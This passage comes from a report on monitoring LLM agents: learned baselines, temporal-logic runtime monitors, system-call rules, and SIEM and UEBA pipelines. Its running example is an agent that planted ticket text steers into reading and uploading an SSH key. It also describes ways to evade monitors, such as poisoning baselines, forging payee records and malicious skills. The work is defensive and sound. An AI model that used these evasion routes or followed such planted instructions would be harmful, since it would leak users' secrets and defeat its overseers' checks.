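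An operator can retrain the detector after an agent is updated, and the hour of processor time costs very little. Collecting the new data is harder. The updated agent has to complete enough normal runs to train on, and until then the detector is either switched off or sending analysts too many alerts. The operator can collect the data before release by running the new version on copies of past tasks. Recording the version of the model, prompt and tool list with each event also helps, because it keeps the detector from mixing data from different versions. But each version then has a shorter history, so the detector may have too little data to learn what is normal, as it does with a new agent.

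The workload can change even if the agent does not. Suppose that after a service outage, many customers attach log files to their tickets, and the reader's file reads rise from 1 to 50 per 1,000 ticket fetches. Each read still scores 10 bits under the old baseline, so the operator receives 50 alerts instead of one. A rolling baseline, which uses only the last month of data, adapts to such a change within weeks. But it also flags legitimate work that happens once a quarter, because the previous occurrence is more than a month old.

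**Unsafe behaviour already in the training data** causes the opposite error. In the worked example, the single past file read may itself have been a theft, but this would make little difference because a second file read would still score about 10 bits. If the data instead contained 940 summaries, 49 searches and 11 thefts, the 990th of the sorted scores, which sets the threshold, would belong to a file read. No step could then score above the threshold, and the detector would never flag the theft again. An attacker could produce this result with a rolling baseline by spreading 11 thefts over a month, if analysts had dismissed the first alerts.

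TraceAegis is more vulnerable in one respect, because a unit becomes familiar after appearing only once. It is designed to add learned relations between tools but never remove them, so a relation learned from an attack would remain even after later normal runs. The check on conditions might still catch a repeat of the attack. Liu and colleagues trained TraceAegis on runs they knew to be normal and did not test it with a contaminated history.

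An operator can reduce the risk by reviewing the rarest events in the training data by hand. In the original example that means checking one file read, but a system with hundreds of agents and tools could have thousands of rare events. The operator could also require an action to appear in the work of several unrelated users before it counts as normal. This makes it harder for one attacker to shift the baseline, but it also means that legitimate new behaviour takes longer to be accepted. Frequent updates help the baseline adapt to new workloads but weaken its protection against contamination, because it also adapts to an attack sooner.

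### How early a failure can be detected

An alert is most useful while an agent can still be stopped. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on the first 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of each run. They used 376 runs of coding agents from the SWE-Gym collection and 660 runs of customer-service agents from the tau-bench benchmark. Many of the detectors learned from labelled examples of success and failure, which should give them an advantage over detectors that learn only normal behaviour.

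The researchers measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and they used 0.70 as the threshold for a useful warning.

On the coding runs, the data do not establish any early benefit from using the dependencies between steps, such as which step had used an earlier step's result. After 25 per cent of a run, a model that used only the number and types of events scored 0.63, and one that also used the dependencies scored 0.74. But failed runs in this collection tend to be shorter than successful ones, and the first model could represent the effect of length only as a straight line. When the researchers allowed a curve, size alone scored 0.79, and adding the dependencies improved the score by 0.005, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.010 to 0.020.

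The percentages also depend on the total length of the run, which is unknown during live use. At step ten of a 40-step run, nobody can tell that the run is 25 per cent complete. A detector that always receives exactly a quarter of the run can also infer the total length, which is itself a sign of failure in the coding data. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn against taking a good result at 25 per cent as evidence that an alarm would work in real time. Scoring every run after a fixed number of steps or minutes would be a fairer test for live use.

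On the customer-service runs, where length carried little information, no detector reached 0.70 at any point, even with the complete run.

Elaborate designs did not clearly outperform simple ones either. On complete coding runs, an off-the-shelf detector using basic counts scored 0.765, and an adapted version of GUARDIAN, a graph-based detector for agents, scored 0.767. Several other graph detectors' scores varied widely with the random seed used in training. One of them had the highest score of any detector, 0.850, but its average over 20 seeds was lower. A team that tests such a detector with only one seed could therefore choose it because of a lucky result.

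All these figures concern task failure. A run in which an agent stole a key and then completed the task would count as a success in this data, so CatchBench does not directly estimate how early a detector could flag a theft.

### What injected faults can show

Real failures with reliable labels are scarce, so researchers often insert faults themselves, which lets them know exactly which step they changed. If a detector misses one of these faults, it has a blind spot for that kind of fault. A successful detection is harder to interpret, because the detector may have picked up a side effect of how the researchers inserted the fault.

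CatchBench, for example, created its first set of faults by altering the recorded link between a step and the earlier step whose result it used. This broke a pattern that held in every untouched run, so a simple rule that checked for the pattern found every fault. A perfect score on this set therefore requires no understanding of agents. For its second set, CatchBench changed a value in a tool call and rebuilt the links from the altered record, so the faults no longer broke the pattern.

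Zhao and colleagues propose five conditions for accepting injected faults as evidence. Each fault must correspond to a documented kind of failure, no trivial rule may detect it, and altered runs must otherwise resemble normal ones. The labels must not depend on any detector, and people must confirm that the faults are real. The first set of injected faults failed the second condition because a trivial rule could detect its faults. The researchers could not determine whether the second set met the first three conditions, and nobody had yet validated either set by hand. They kept both sets only for diagnosing detectors and drew no conclusions from them about real failures.

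The same concern applies to the tests of LumiMAS and TraceAegis, which relied largely on failures that the researchers had built or provoked. In the clinic data for TraceAegis, normal runs averaged 4.7 tool calls, abnormal runs with unfamiliar sequences averaged 3.4, and abnormal runs with familiar sequences but wrong content averaged 6.6. The purchasing data follow the same pattern, with averages of 9.0, 7.3 and 10.2. Length alone might therefore separate some abnormal runs from normal ones. Liu and colleagues compared TraceAegis with language models, but not with a detector that only counts calls. Such a detector would have needed almost no compute and would have shown how much of the result came from length.

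Even well-made injected faults cannot show how often failures occur in real use, because the researchers decide how many to insert. They also cannot show the detector's recall against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker would try to keep the number and order of calls and the wording of messages close to the baseline, whereas the web-page attack that LumiMAS detected so well made the agent follow link after link.

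## Rules and specifications for agent behaviour

A rule specifies what must or must not happen during a run, regardless of how often it has happened before. In the ticket example, one rule would be that the reader must not make a web request after reading a key unless a person has approved the request. Unlike the learned baseline worked out by hand, this rule separates the theft from a harmless look at a log file, because a log file is not a key. It would also keep flagging the theft no matter how often it recurred.

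### The ticket rule in temporal logic

To check a rule automatically, software needs it in a form with only one reading. The usual choice is temporal logic, which adds operators for the order of events to ordinary logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes it as the dominant language for specifications in the verification of agents. Let *w* be true at an event where the reader makes a web request, *k* at an event where it reads a private key, and *a* at an event where a person approves a web request. The rule is then:

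□(*w* → (¬◆*k* ∨ ◆*a*))

The box means "at every event" and the diamond means "at this event or an earlier one". The other symbols are the usual ones for "if … then", "not" and "or". The whole formula means that whenever the reader makes a web request, either it has not read a key so far or a person has approved a request.

A monitor is software that checks a rule against a stream of events. For this rule, it only has to remember whether the reader has read a key and whether a person has approved a request, however long the run lasts:

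| Event | Key read so far (◆*k*) | Approval so far (◆*a*) | Web request now (*w*) | Condition in the brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 to E5: request, handover, ticket fetch, model calls | No | No | No | True |
| E6: key read | Yes | No | No | True |
| E7: upload | Yes | No | Yes | False |
| E8: summary | Yes | No | No | True |

The run breaks the rule at E7. In the harmless run, ◆*k* stays false and the web lookup passes.

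The formula is looser than the rule in plain words. Suppose the user had approved a lookup on a documentation site at 10:02:04. ◆*a* would then stay true for the rest of the run, and the upload of the key would pass. A stricter version ties each approval to an address *d*:

□∀*d* (*w*(*d*) → (¬◆*k* ∨ ◆*a*(*d*)))

Whoever writes the rule also has to decide which agents' events to check together. If the reader had put the key in its summary and the orchestrator had posted it, a monitor that tracked each agent separately would raise no alert, because the agent making the request had not read a key. Tracking all the events in a trace together would catch this. Tracking the whole system together would too, but once a deployment agent had routinely used a key in the morning, every other agent's web requests would break the rule for the rest of the day.

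Some rules require an action instead of forbidding one. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example that a confirmation must follow every refund. Such a rule stays pending while the agent runs, because the confirmation may still come, and fails only if the session ends without one. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows why such rules are useful with two runs that give the same answer, although only one looked anything up. A rule requiring a lookup would distinguish the two.

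### Runtime verification

Checking a run against a written specification is called runtime verification. Engineers used it on conventional software and robots before they applied it to agents. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes AgenticRV, which connects several kinds of monitor to one agent system. It processes an event in four steps:

1. An adapter converts the event to a common format. AgenticRV has adapters for the agent framework LangGraph, for MCP and for A2A.
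2. For each monitor, AgenticRV selects the fields that the monitor may receive and converts them to its input. A temporal monitor might receive three yes-or-no values, while a content checker receives the address and the text.
3. Each monitor returns a verdict in its own terms, and AgenticRV translates it into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error".
4. A policy combines the verdicts and chooses a reaction that the adapter can carry out, such as blocking the call.

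AgenticRV divides events into observation events, which report an action without delaying it, and decision events, for which the adapter holds the action until the monitors return their verdicts. AgenticRV can stop the upload of the key in E7 only if E7 is a decision event. Otherwise, an analyst receives an alert but the upload is not blocked. An event recorded before a call starts is not necessarily a decision event, because the adapter can report the call and still let it proceed. Through A2A, AgenticRV can hold an outgoing message to a remote agent, but it can only observe the status updates that the agent sends back.

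Blocking raises a further problem because, under the formula above, an attempted upload by the reader permanently breaks the rule for that run. A monitor that blocked everything after a violation would also reject a later upload that the user had approved. Resetting the monitor would be worse, because it would erase the record that the key was read, and a second attempt at the theft would pass. Ferrando's solution checks only whether the current request is permissible given what has actually happened, and keeps the failed attempt in a separate audit record.

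Ferrando proves that AgenticRV prevents unsafe actions if four conditions hold: every action passes through an adapter that can hold it, the system checks and releases actions one at a time, a mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe action, and a rejection or failure always blocks the action. The proof also assumes correct adapters, event delivery and policy. The script version of the ticket theft violates the first condition.

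The main test used an agent workflow that responds to computer incidents. A temporal monitor allowed a repair only if an approval had come within the last six steps and a saved checkpoint within the last three. It also blocked reports labelled as secret. A second monitor, written as an ordinary program, checked each report's destination and text. Scripted sequences produced 34 requests, 6 of them unsafe under the chosen requirements. All 6 unsafe requests went through with no monitor, 2 with either monitor alone, and none with both. No configuration blocked any of the 28 safe requests. Ferrando wrote the requests and the rules, and no language model chose the actions, so the test shows that the parts work together but doesn't measure how often they would stop a real agent.

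A second test is more informative about systems with several sources of events. One part of the workflow recorded approvals in LangGraph, and another sent reports through MCP. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier from the events, the monitor let through a report on one incident because of an approval for another. When the temporal monitor received only the MCP events, it received no approvals and blocked both legitimate reports. Dropping irrelevant events can also cause errors, because "within the last six steps" counts only the events that reach the monitor, so an old approval can be counted as recent.

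### Tests on recorded attacks and live tasks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules on runs recorded by other researchers. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending data out. On GPT-4o's runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text is meant to redirect an agent, the rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the 1,931 successful attacks. They also flagged 29.3 per cent of the 123 runs without an attack. In 52.4 per cent of the successful attacks, a rule flagged something before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier.

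The rules raised so many false alarms because the AgentDojo records contain no approvals. The user sends a single message in each run and cannot approve anything later. Without approvals, the rules flag every risky action, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of tool names would have done the same. In tau-bench, customers talk to the agent throughout, and in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 runs they explicitly give permission before the agent changes anything. The lack of approvals is therefore due to how researchers collect attack data, and a company whose agents ask for approval could provide the missing data.

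A narrower rule can partly make up for missing approvals. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the general rule on payments flagged 79.2 per cent of successful attacks and 11 of 25 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues replaced it with a rule that flags a payment only if the recipient does not appear in earlier account data. The narrower rule flagged 70.0 per cent of the attacks and 6 of the 25 harmless runs.

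The narrower rule relies on the record of past payees, which an attacker can influence. When the researchers planted a line that looked like an account entry for the attacker, 94 per cent of the flagged runs passed. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had made. After this change, none of the planted lines worked, and detection did not fall. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still defeat the rule.

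Xiao and colleagues tested rules on live agents. Their system, ContrAgent, checks each tool call before it runs. They used SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with written procedures, and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Median added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
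| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

ContrAgent blocked as many forbidden tasks as the second model and stopped far less legitimate work. The test conditions favoured ContrAgent, because every task came with an explicit procedure that could be translated into rules. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

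### AgentSpy: rules over system calls

The rules so far apply to tool calls, so they miss what happens inside a script. AgentSpy, the system built by Bühler and colleagues, applies rules to system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system's kernel. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the calls of every program the agent starts. The rules fall into four classes:

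- reading credentials and secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace
- running programs from untrusted locations or gaining privileges
- contacting hosts that are not on the task's list

Each rule tests a single call, so AgentSpy does not have to keep track of earlier events. In the ticket example, it would raise an alert at E6, one event before the temporal rule. But it would also raise one whenever a deployment agent opened a key to log in to a server, unless the operator made an exception. The temporal rule raises an alert only if a web request follows the read.

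Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They took five cases from the Skill-Inject benchmark, one each of data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. An agent ran each case five times with a malicious instruction in the skill and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of these attacks and raised no alert in the 32 runs without an attack.

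All four misses were runs of the backdoor case. Its script added an attacker's address to a project's settings as a place to send code, but the agent never sent any code there. The change stayed inside the workspace, where the rules permit writing. AgentSpy detected the other four cases every time but never the backdoor, so its recall of 78 per cent depends on how often each case happened to succeed. The absence of false alarms in 32 runs is encouraging but weak evidence, because the runs covered only five tasks and, even if they were independent, a false positive rate of up to about 9 per cent would be compatible with that result (1 − 0.05^(1/32)).

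The monitoring tools caused no statistically significant slowdown in 12 comparisons, each with ten runs with the tools and ten without. But run times for the same task varied so much that the comparisons could have detected only a large slowdown. AgentSpy also lets attacks run to completion so that an auditor can observe every step. It can vet a skill before use, but it would need a way to block calls before it could protect a live system.

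### Comparing plans with actions

A specification can also come from the agent itself. *BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) describes a monitoring platform that records the tools an agent intends to use and compares them with the tools it calls. For each session, the platform lists the planned tools the agent called, the unplanned tools it called and the planned tools it did not call, and gives a verdict. If the reader's plan contained only `get_ticket`, the file read and the web request would both count as unplanned. The comparison needs only tool names, so it works even if the operator does not record content.

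Sometimes an agent is right to depart from its plan. Toruk's benchmark includes 150 tasks that test whether an agent can recover when a data source fails. Suppose an agent plans to read a price from a cache, finds the cache unavailable and uses a backup copy. The platform would list the backup tool as unplanned, just as it lists the web request in the theft. An agent that kept to its plan would pass the comparison even though it failed the task.

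Agents can also succeed without following all their instructions. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed their tests. In 15 of them, at least one run passed without using some or all of the guidance supplied with the task. Some of these departures were mistakes that the tests did not catch. In one, the agent correctly identified fabricated citations because their identifiers looked odd, without checking them as instructed.

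The actions can also match a plan that is itself wrong. If the reader agent writes its plan after reading ticket 4812, the planted line can lead it to include the file read and the web request, and the comparison then shows no difference. Writing the plan before the agent reads any outside text avoids this, but the plan then cannot allow for anything the agent learns from that text. Comparing sets of actions also ignores order, arguments and repetition, so 400 customer lookups count the same as one.

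*Sapien* (2026) offers a more flexible design. A policy describes permitted sequences of tool calls and can contain placeholders, each of which expands into a smaller policy during the run. A placeholder for "another source for the price" could allow use of the backup copy without letting the reader open keys. This protects against planted text only if that text cannot influence the smaller policy.

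Toruk reports no results for its comparison of plans with actions, so the comparison's error rates are unknown. The platform can also issue a stop command, but the agent has to fetch and obey it.

### Limits of rules

A rule can detect only the kinds of violation its author anticipated. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs from SOPBench, and ContrAgent detected 75.1 per cent of them. Correcting the most influential piece of information that the rules relied on raised this only to 75.4 per cent. The researchers attribute the remaining missed runs to violations that no rule covered, even though the rules came from complete written procedures.

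The choice of logic also limits what a rule can express. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that the simplest temporal logic cannot calculate rates or totals. A limit of 20 customer lookups per ticket therefore needs a monitor that can count lookups.

Some prohibitions depend on the meaning of an agent's output. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) gives a specification for an agent that looks for money laundering at a bank. The agent may file reports on suspicious activity but may not approve loans, and a monitor can check both rules from the names of the tools it uses. The agent must also never reveal to a customer that it has filed a report about them. An email saying "we had to pass your transfer on to the authorities" would break this rule without using any telltale word. *Sapien* uses a language model to check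 such conditions. The model can judge meaning, but it can also make mistakes or be misled by hostile text.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. On R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records, the five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones. They attribute the low detection rate to harm that lies in the content of messages. ContrAgent detected 87.0 per cent of the unsafe records in the same set, with a precision of 97.0 per cent, so more specific rules can evidently detect far more. But Xiao and colleagues derived ContrAgent's rules from the benchmark's own list of risks, and a company rarely has such a close description of the incidents it will face.

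The event may also lack information about permission. The ticket rule requires approval from a trusted source, not just the reader's own claim that the user approved the upload. Ferrando's tests included one such false claim, and AgenticRV correctly ignored it.

A check that can block actions adds delay, although the software can be fast. In AgenticRV, a guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds without monitors and 1.17 milliseconds with eight monitors that did no real work. Waiting for a person to approve a request can take minutes or hours. The operator must also decide whether to allow or block an action when a monitor fails or responds too late. If the action is allowed, it goes unchecked, but if it is blocked, a faulty monitor can stop the agents' work.

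Blocking can also stop legitimate work even when the monitor functions correctly. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, ContrAgent reduced the share of permitted tasks completed from 90 to 83 per cent, because the agent did not retry after a block. Some rules also forbid actions that do little harm. Xiao and colleagues checked customer-service runs by Claude 3.7 against a written policy that forbids the agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Of the runs that achieved the right outcome, 97 to 99 per cent broke this rule, so enforcing it by blocking would have interrupted almost all of them.

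One argument for rules is that they are explainable. An AgentSpy alert identifies the rule, the system call and the program that made it, so an analyst can start from a specific fact. ContrAgent gives the agent a similar explanation, for example that it must check the policy before issuing a refund. Rules also need no history, so they work from an agent's first day, and they can survive a change of model. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94 to 45 per cent with the procedure in the prompt, but stayed at 98 per cent with ContrAgent. Adding a weather tool, which made LumiMAS flag nearly everything, would not affect a rule about keys.

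Rules still need maintenance, because someone has to connect their terms to actual tools. Kekatos and colleagues did this by searching tool names for word fragments. In an early version, the fragment "ack", which they used as one sign of an approval, also matched unrelated Slack tools. After corrections, the method still classified only 47 of 54 tools exactly as a person had. If a developer gives the reader agent a new upload tool, the ticket rule does not cover that tool until someone adds it to the definition of a web request.

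## Security information systems applied to agents

A rule or baseline helps only if its alerts reach people who can act on them. In most large organisations, those people work in the security operations centre (SOC), so a security team has to fit agent events into each stage of its security information and event management (SIEM) system.

### Parsing and enrichment

Parsing extracts the fields that rules need. For E6, where the reader agent opens the key, these are the time, agent, tool and file path. The path can be hard to extract because instrumentation may store a tool's arguments as a single structured string. If the parser does not also parse that string, the SIEM still stores E6, but a rule for reads from the .ssh directory has no path to check and never raises an alert. Similar failures occur when makers use different names for the same field, which normalisation has to prevent.

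Enrichment adds facts that the record lacks. The SIEM might add from the identity directory that the reader runs under the account `svc-support`, which belongs to the support team. It might add from the asset inventory that the reader's machine, `app-07`, is a production server with the network address 10.0.4.17. The SIEM has to look these facts up promptly or use records that show when each fact was true. Cloud platforms can create and delete machines within minutes, so an address that belonged to the reader's machine at 10:02 may belong to another team's machine by 10:10.

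### Joining three records of the theft

Correlation joins records that different sensors wrote about the same activity. Suppose the SIEM holds these three about the ticket theft:

| Source | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trace (E6) | 10:02:09 | Trace T, reader agent, `read_file`, the key's path, machine `app-07`, process 4411 |
| Endpoint (EDR) | 10:02:09 | On `app-07`, process 4411 opened the key file |
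| Network (firewall) | 10:02:11 | 10.0.4.17 sent 1,900 bytes to status.example.net |

A correlation rule could join them as follows:

1. The endpoint record matches a condition, "a process opened a private key", and starts the search.
2. The asset inventory gives 10.0.4.17 as the address of `app-07`. The SIEM looks for traffic from that address to an unapproved destination in the next 60 seconds and finds the upload.
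3. It looks for agent events from process 4411 on `app-07` within two seconds of the file read, finds E6 and takes its trace identifier, T.
4. It raises an alert and attaches every event in trace T, including the user's request at E1 and the ticket's text at E4.

The rule starts from the endpoint record because that record exists even if the reader opens the key through a script. In that case a different process opens the file, so step 3 also has to accept processes that 4411 started.

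Without the agent trace, an analyst would know only that a program opened a key and then contacted an outside server, which deployment tools do every day. *Can You See What Your AI Saw?* (Ayenson, 2026), a talk from the software company Elastic, describes a similar case in which an EDR product records a `curl` command, which transfers data over the web. A developer may have typed the command, or an agent may have run it after reading a poisoned project file. The endpoint and network records confirm the file read and the connection without relying on the agent's own log. Only the content of E7 shows that the key was in the upload. The three records do not prove this even together, because encryption hides the body of the upload from the firewall.

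A longer time window can catch slower attacks but produces more accidental pairs. Step 2 matches events by machine, so it can pair unrelated events on `app-07`. If deployment agents there open keys 20 times an hour, and the machine makes 30 unrelated connections an hour to unapproved addresses, a 60-second window produces about ten accidental pairs an hour (20 × 30 ÷ 60). A ten-minute window produces about 100, and would still miss AgentLoupe's scheduled job, which contacts the attacker an hour later. Matching by process as well would remove most of the accidental pairs, but the firewall does not record processes, so the team would need connection records from the endpoint.

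The SIEM also has to apply the window to the time events happened, not the time it received them. If agent records arrive once an hour, step 3 finds nothing at first, and the SIEM has to repeat the search later.

Amazon Web Services' GuardDuty looks for unusual calls to cloud services, such as an agent using a service for the first time. For multi-agent systems, AWS recommends joining these findings with the agents' coordination logs. Its *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* lists keeping the two apart as a common mistake, because investigators then lack the context they need to interpret an unusual call.

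### Risk scores and cases

Many SIEMs add up points for rule matches instead of raising an alert for each one. In a hypothetical scheme, a support agent reading a key scores 40, an upload to a new address scores 40, and a run that has read text from outside the company scores 20. The SIEM multiplies the total by 1.5 on production servers and opens a case at 120. The ticket theft meets all three conditions on a production server, so it scores 150. The points reflect someone's judgement of what matters, so the score is not a probability, and 150 does not mean twice the danger of 75.

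The team also has to decide whether to add up points by account, by running copy or by delegation. If 60 copies of the reader share the account `svc-support`, and each adds two harmless points a day, the account reaches 120 every day. A score kept for each running copy disappears when that copy shuts down, and an attack spread over several copies may never reach the threshold. Adding up points by delegation, where the records identify one, suits this theft better because the total covers one piece of work across agents.

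The SIEM then creates a case. The correlation rule, the temporal rule about web requests and an anomaly detector might each raise an alert about the same run, and the SIEM can use the shared identifier T to put all three alerts in one case. The case should name the people who can answer the analyst's questions. In the ticket example, the analyst would ask the user what she requested and ask the support team whether the reader ever needs an SSH key.

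### Behaviour analytics for agents

Many companies already classify agents as insiders. Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers, and 78 per cent included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). Seventy-nine per cent said AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. Trellix sells security products, so these are a vendor's figures.

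User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) products are the usual tool for insider risk. They work best when one person uses an account for years and has fairly regular habits. Agents differ from such users in several ways that affect the baseline of normal behavior.

**Short-lived identities** may have no past behavior to compare with. *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from the UEBA vendor Exabeam, acknowledges that many agents exist for one operation and end before a product can build a baseline for them. In *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that a software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team that has the network traffic from such an agent may still be unable to tell which agent produced it.

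The remedy for short-lived agents is to attach the baseline to something that lasts longer, such as the agent's role or the workflow. AWS recommends measuring, for each workflow, message rates between agents, number of runs, response times, errors for each pair of agents, and changes in which agents communicate. The last measure would show a reader agent starting to send messages to a deployment agent, even if both agents were a minute old.

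A team that runs **many copies of one agent** can collect a history faster. If 200 copies of the reader each handle five tickets a day, the team has 1,000 examples in a day, whereas one copy would need 200 days. The detector still has to score each run separately, because an average can hide one unusual run. If one copy looks up 400 customer records on a ticket that needs one, the average over 1,000 tickets rises only from 1 to 1.4. UEBA products also compare people with their peers, and a team could compare copies of an agent in the same way to find one that behaves differently. This comparison wouldn't work if all the copies read the same planted text, because they would change together.

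**Inherited permissions** mix two kinds of behaviour in one account. Exabeam explains that logs record each action under the credential the agent used for it, so one agent's work can appear under several identities.

The mixture can also hide a human thief. In the earlier example of Denning's test, the account averaged 20 files an hour and the limit was 40. Suppose an agent now uses the account in one hour out of ten and opens about 200 files in that hour. The mean rises to 38, the standard deviation to about 54 and the limit to about 255. A thief who copied 200 files in an hour would now stay under the limit, though the same copying would have set off an alert before the agent began using the account.

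**Agents have no working hours**, which removes one of the most useful signs of a stolen account. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an Exabeam executive argues that activity at 3 a.m. is not suspicious in itself for an agent, and that contacting dozens of services within seconds can be part of ordinary work. Instead of the time, a detector can check what started the work. Work at 3 a.m. on a newly filed ticket is normal for a reader agent, but work without a request or a schedule deserves attention at any hour.

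### What vendors claim and what security teams report

Vendors have started to sell UEBA for agents. Help Net Security's *Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage* covers Exabeam's January 2026 release, which adds baselines for agents, a single timeline for investigating their activity and an assessment of how prepared a company is. Exabeam claims to be the first company to apply UEBA to AI agents, starting in September 2025 with those on what is now Google's Gemini Enterprise.

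Securonix added agent detection to its SIEM in August 2026. Help Net Security's *Securonix enhances Unified Defense SIEM with AI agent detection* lists what the company says the product detects, including abnormal agent activity, risky tool calls, unusual prompts and unapproved AI tools. The company also claims its data-routing software can reduce SIEM data costs by 30 to 50 per cent by sending investigation and compliance data to cheaper pipelines.

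These are the vendors' own claims. Neither announcement includes recall figures, a false positive rate or a test against another product, so the announcements show what is on sale but not how well it works.

Security teams differ in how well they say they can set baselines for agents. In a survey published in November 2026 by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, 46 per cent of respondents called their organisations not at all effective at it. About two in five called them very or extremely effective, according to Pogorelec, which leaves about one in seven in between. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* reports that the sample was 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. It gives a slightly different figure, 43.6 per cent, for those who had difficulty defining a baseline.

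Other answers in the survey are hard to reconcile with this one. About 72 per cent of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. Yet only about half kept baselines for AI agents, while 76 per cent kept them for user sign-ins. Part of the difference may arise because "non-human identities" also covers service accounts that run the same backup every night, which are much easier to model than agents. Respondents were giving opinions of their own organisations, and the survey did not test any detector. Abnormal AI's field CISO attributed the difficulty partly to companies not knowing which agents they have, and advised them to give each agent an owner who defines its normal behaviour.

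### Salesforce: alerts without reading prompts

Salesforce has described a large system that does keep such baselines for Agentforce, the platform on which its customers build their own agents. In their March 2026 conference talk, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) reported that their detector reduces 1.8 million daily prompts to fewer than 30 alerts without reading the prompts. According to a third-party write-up with the same title, based on the talk's transcript, the platform serves 55,000 organisations, and more than 12,000 different agents are active each day.

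The prompts belong to Salesforce's customers, so the security team works from execution data, such as tool calls and database queries. The detector keeps separate baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation. According to the speakers, an agent's behaviour is more constrained than a person's, so the agent's baseline produces fewer false positives than the user's. Combining the three suppresses noise further. For example, when a sales manager uses an export agent for the first time and downloads a full contact list, this is unusual for her but ordinary for the agent and the organisation, so the combined score stays low.

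The three baselines are not independent checks, however, because one large, legitimate export could be unusual for the user, the agent and the organisation at once. If each flagged 1 per cent of harmless sessions and their errors were independent, all three would flag only one harmless session in a million. Because their errors can overlap, the true rate must be higher.

The most useful features were simple. The detector counts database calls in each session, measures what share of the available data the agent read, and checks how often agents normally read the same fields and whether Salesforce marks those fields as personal data. It then measures how many standard deviations the session lies from each baseline. The team dropped a score for the complexity of database queries, which it had tried because it expected thieves to write complicated ones. Agents write the queries themselves, so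 the score mostly reflected how a customer had designed the agent. Retraining took a third as long after the team reduced the input from several joined tables to one.

The system was still a pilot at the time of the talk. It scores sessions in batches, and detection takes 12 to 24 hours, which is too late to stop a theft. The team plans to score sessions while they run and to end the most extreme ones automatically, but only after the detector has passed an exercise with staged attacks. Salesforce warns of a similar delay in another of its products, Threat Detection, where some anomaly events can take hours because the software has to move raw logs to a central system and compare them with each account's history. Salesforce recommends fixed rules for blocking in real time.

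A new agent produces extra alerts for about 14 days while its baseline forms. The speakers advised security teams to plan for this so that analysts do not lose trust in the detector. The speakers also had to fix their early engineering logs first, because these recorded what happened but did not link the agent that acted to the user who had started it. Without that link, the team could not distinguish a heavy user from a compromised agent.

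When the detector raises an alert, a language model receives the session's measurements and explains in plain English why the session was unusual. The team kept a simple distance-based method, though it may be less accurate, because a language model can explain it faithfully.

*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* reports that the team tunes the detector to produce the number of alerts it wants, so the figure of fewer than 30 alerts measures workload rather than accuracy. The team was still reviewing past alerts to find out which had been correct, and the write-up gives no precision or recall. The talk therefore shows that a small team could review the output, but not how many attacks the detector missed.

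The choice of features also limits what the system can find. An agent that looked up 400 customer records for one ticket would stand out, but the ticket theft might not, because it involves no unusual database access.

The abstract of *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) describes a related proof of concept that uses more than 30 features and k-means clustering to group agents with similar behaviour and look for those that deviate strongly. The features include scores from the platform's own checks for prompt injection and toxic language. Those checks have to process the text, even if the detector receives only a score.

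### ADR at Uber: the sensor and the two tiers

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's system for agentic detection and response. Uber had run it on employees' MacBooks for more than ten months. It had reached over 7,200 machines and was processing over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Uber's security team can read employees' prompts, and the detector relies on these prompts. The paper's motivating example is nearly the same case as ticket 4812.

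Once an hour, ADR's sensor reads the session files that the coding tools Cursor, Cline and Claude Code save on the employee's computer. It reconstructs each session from these files, without intercepting anything, and sends it to a central system. A session includes the user's prompts, the agent's stated reasoning, and its MCP tool calls with their arguments and results. The sensor also lists the configured MCP servers and installed software packages. Each reading takes 0.182 seconds on average.

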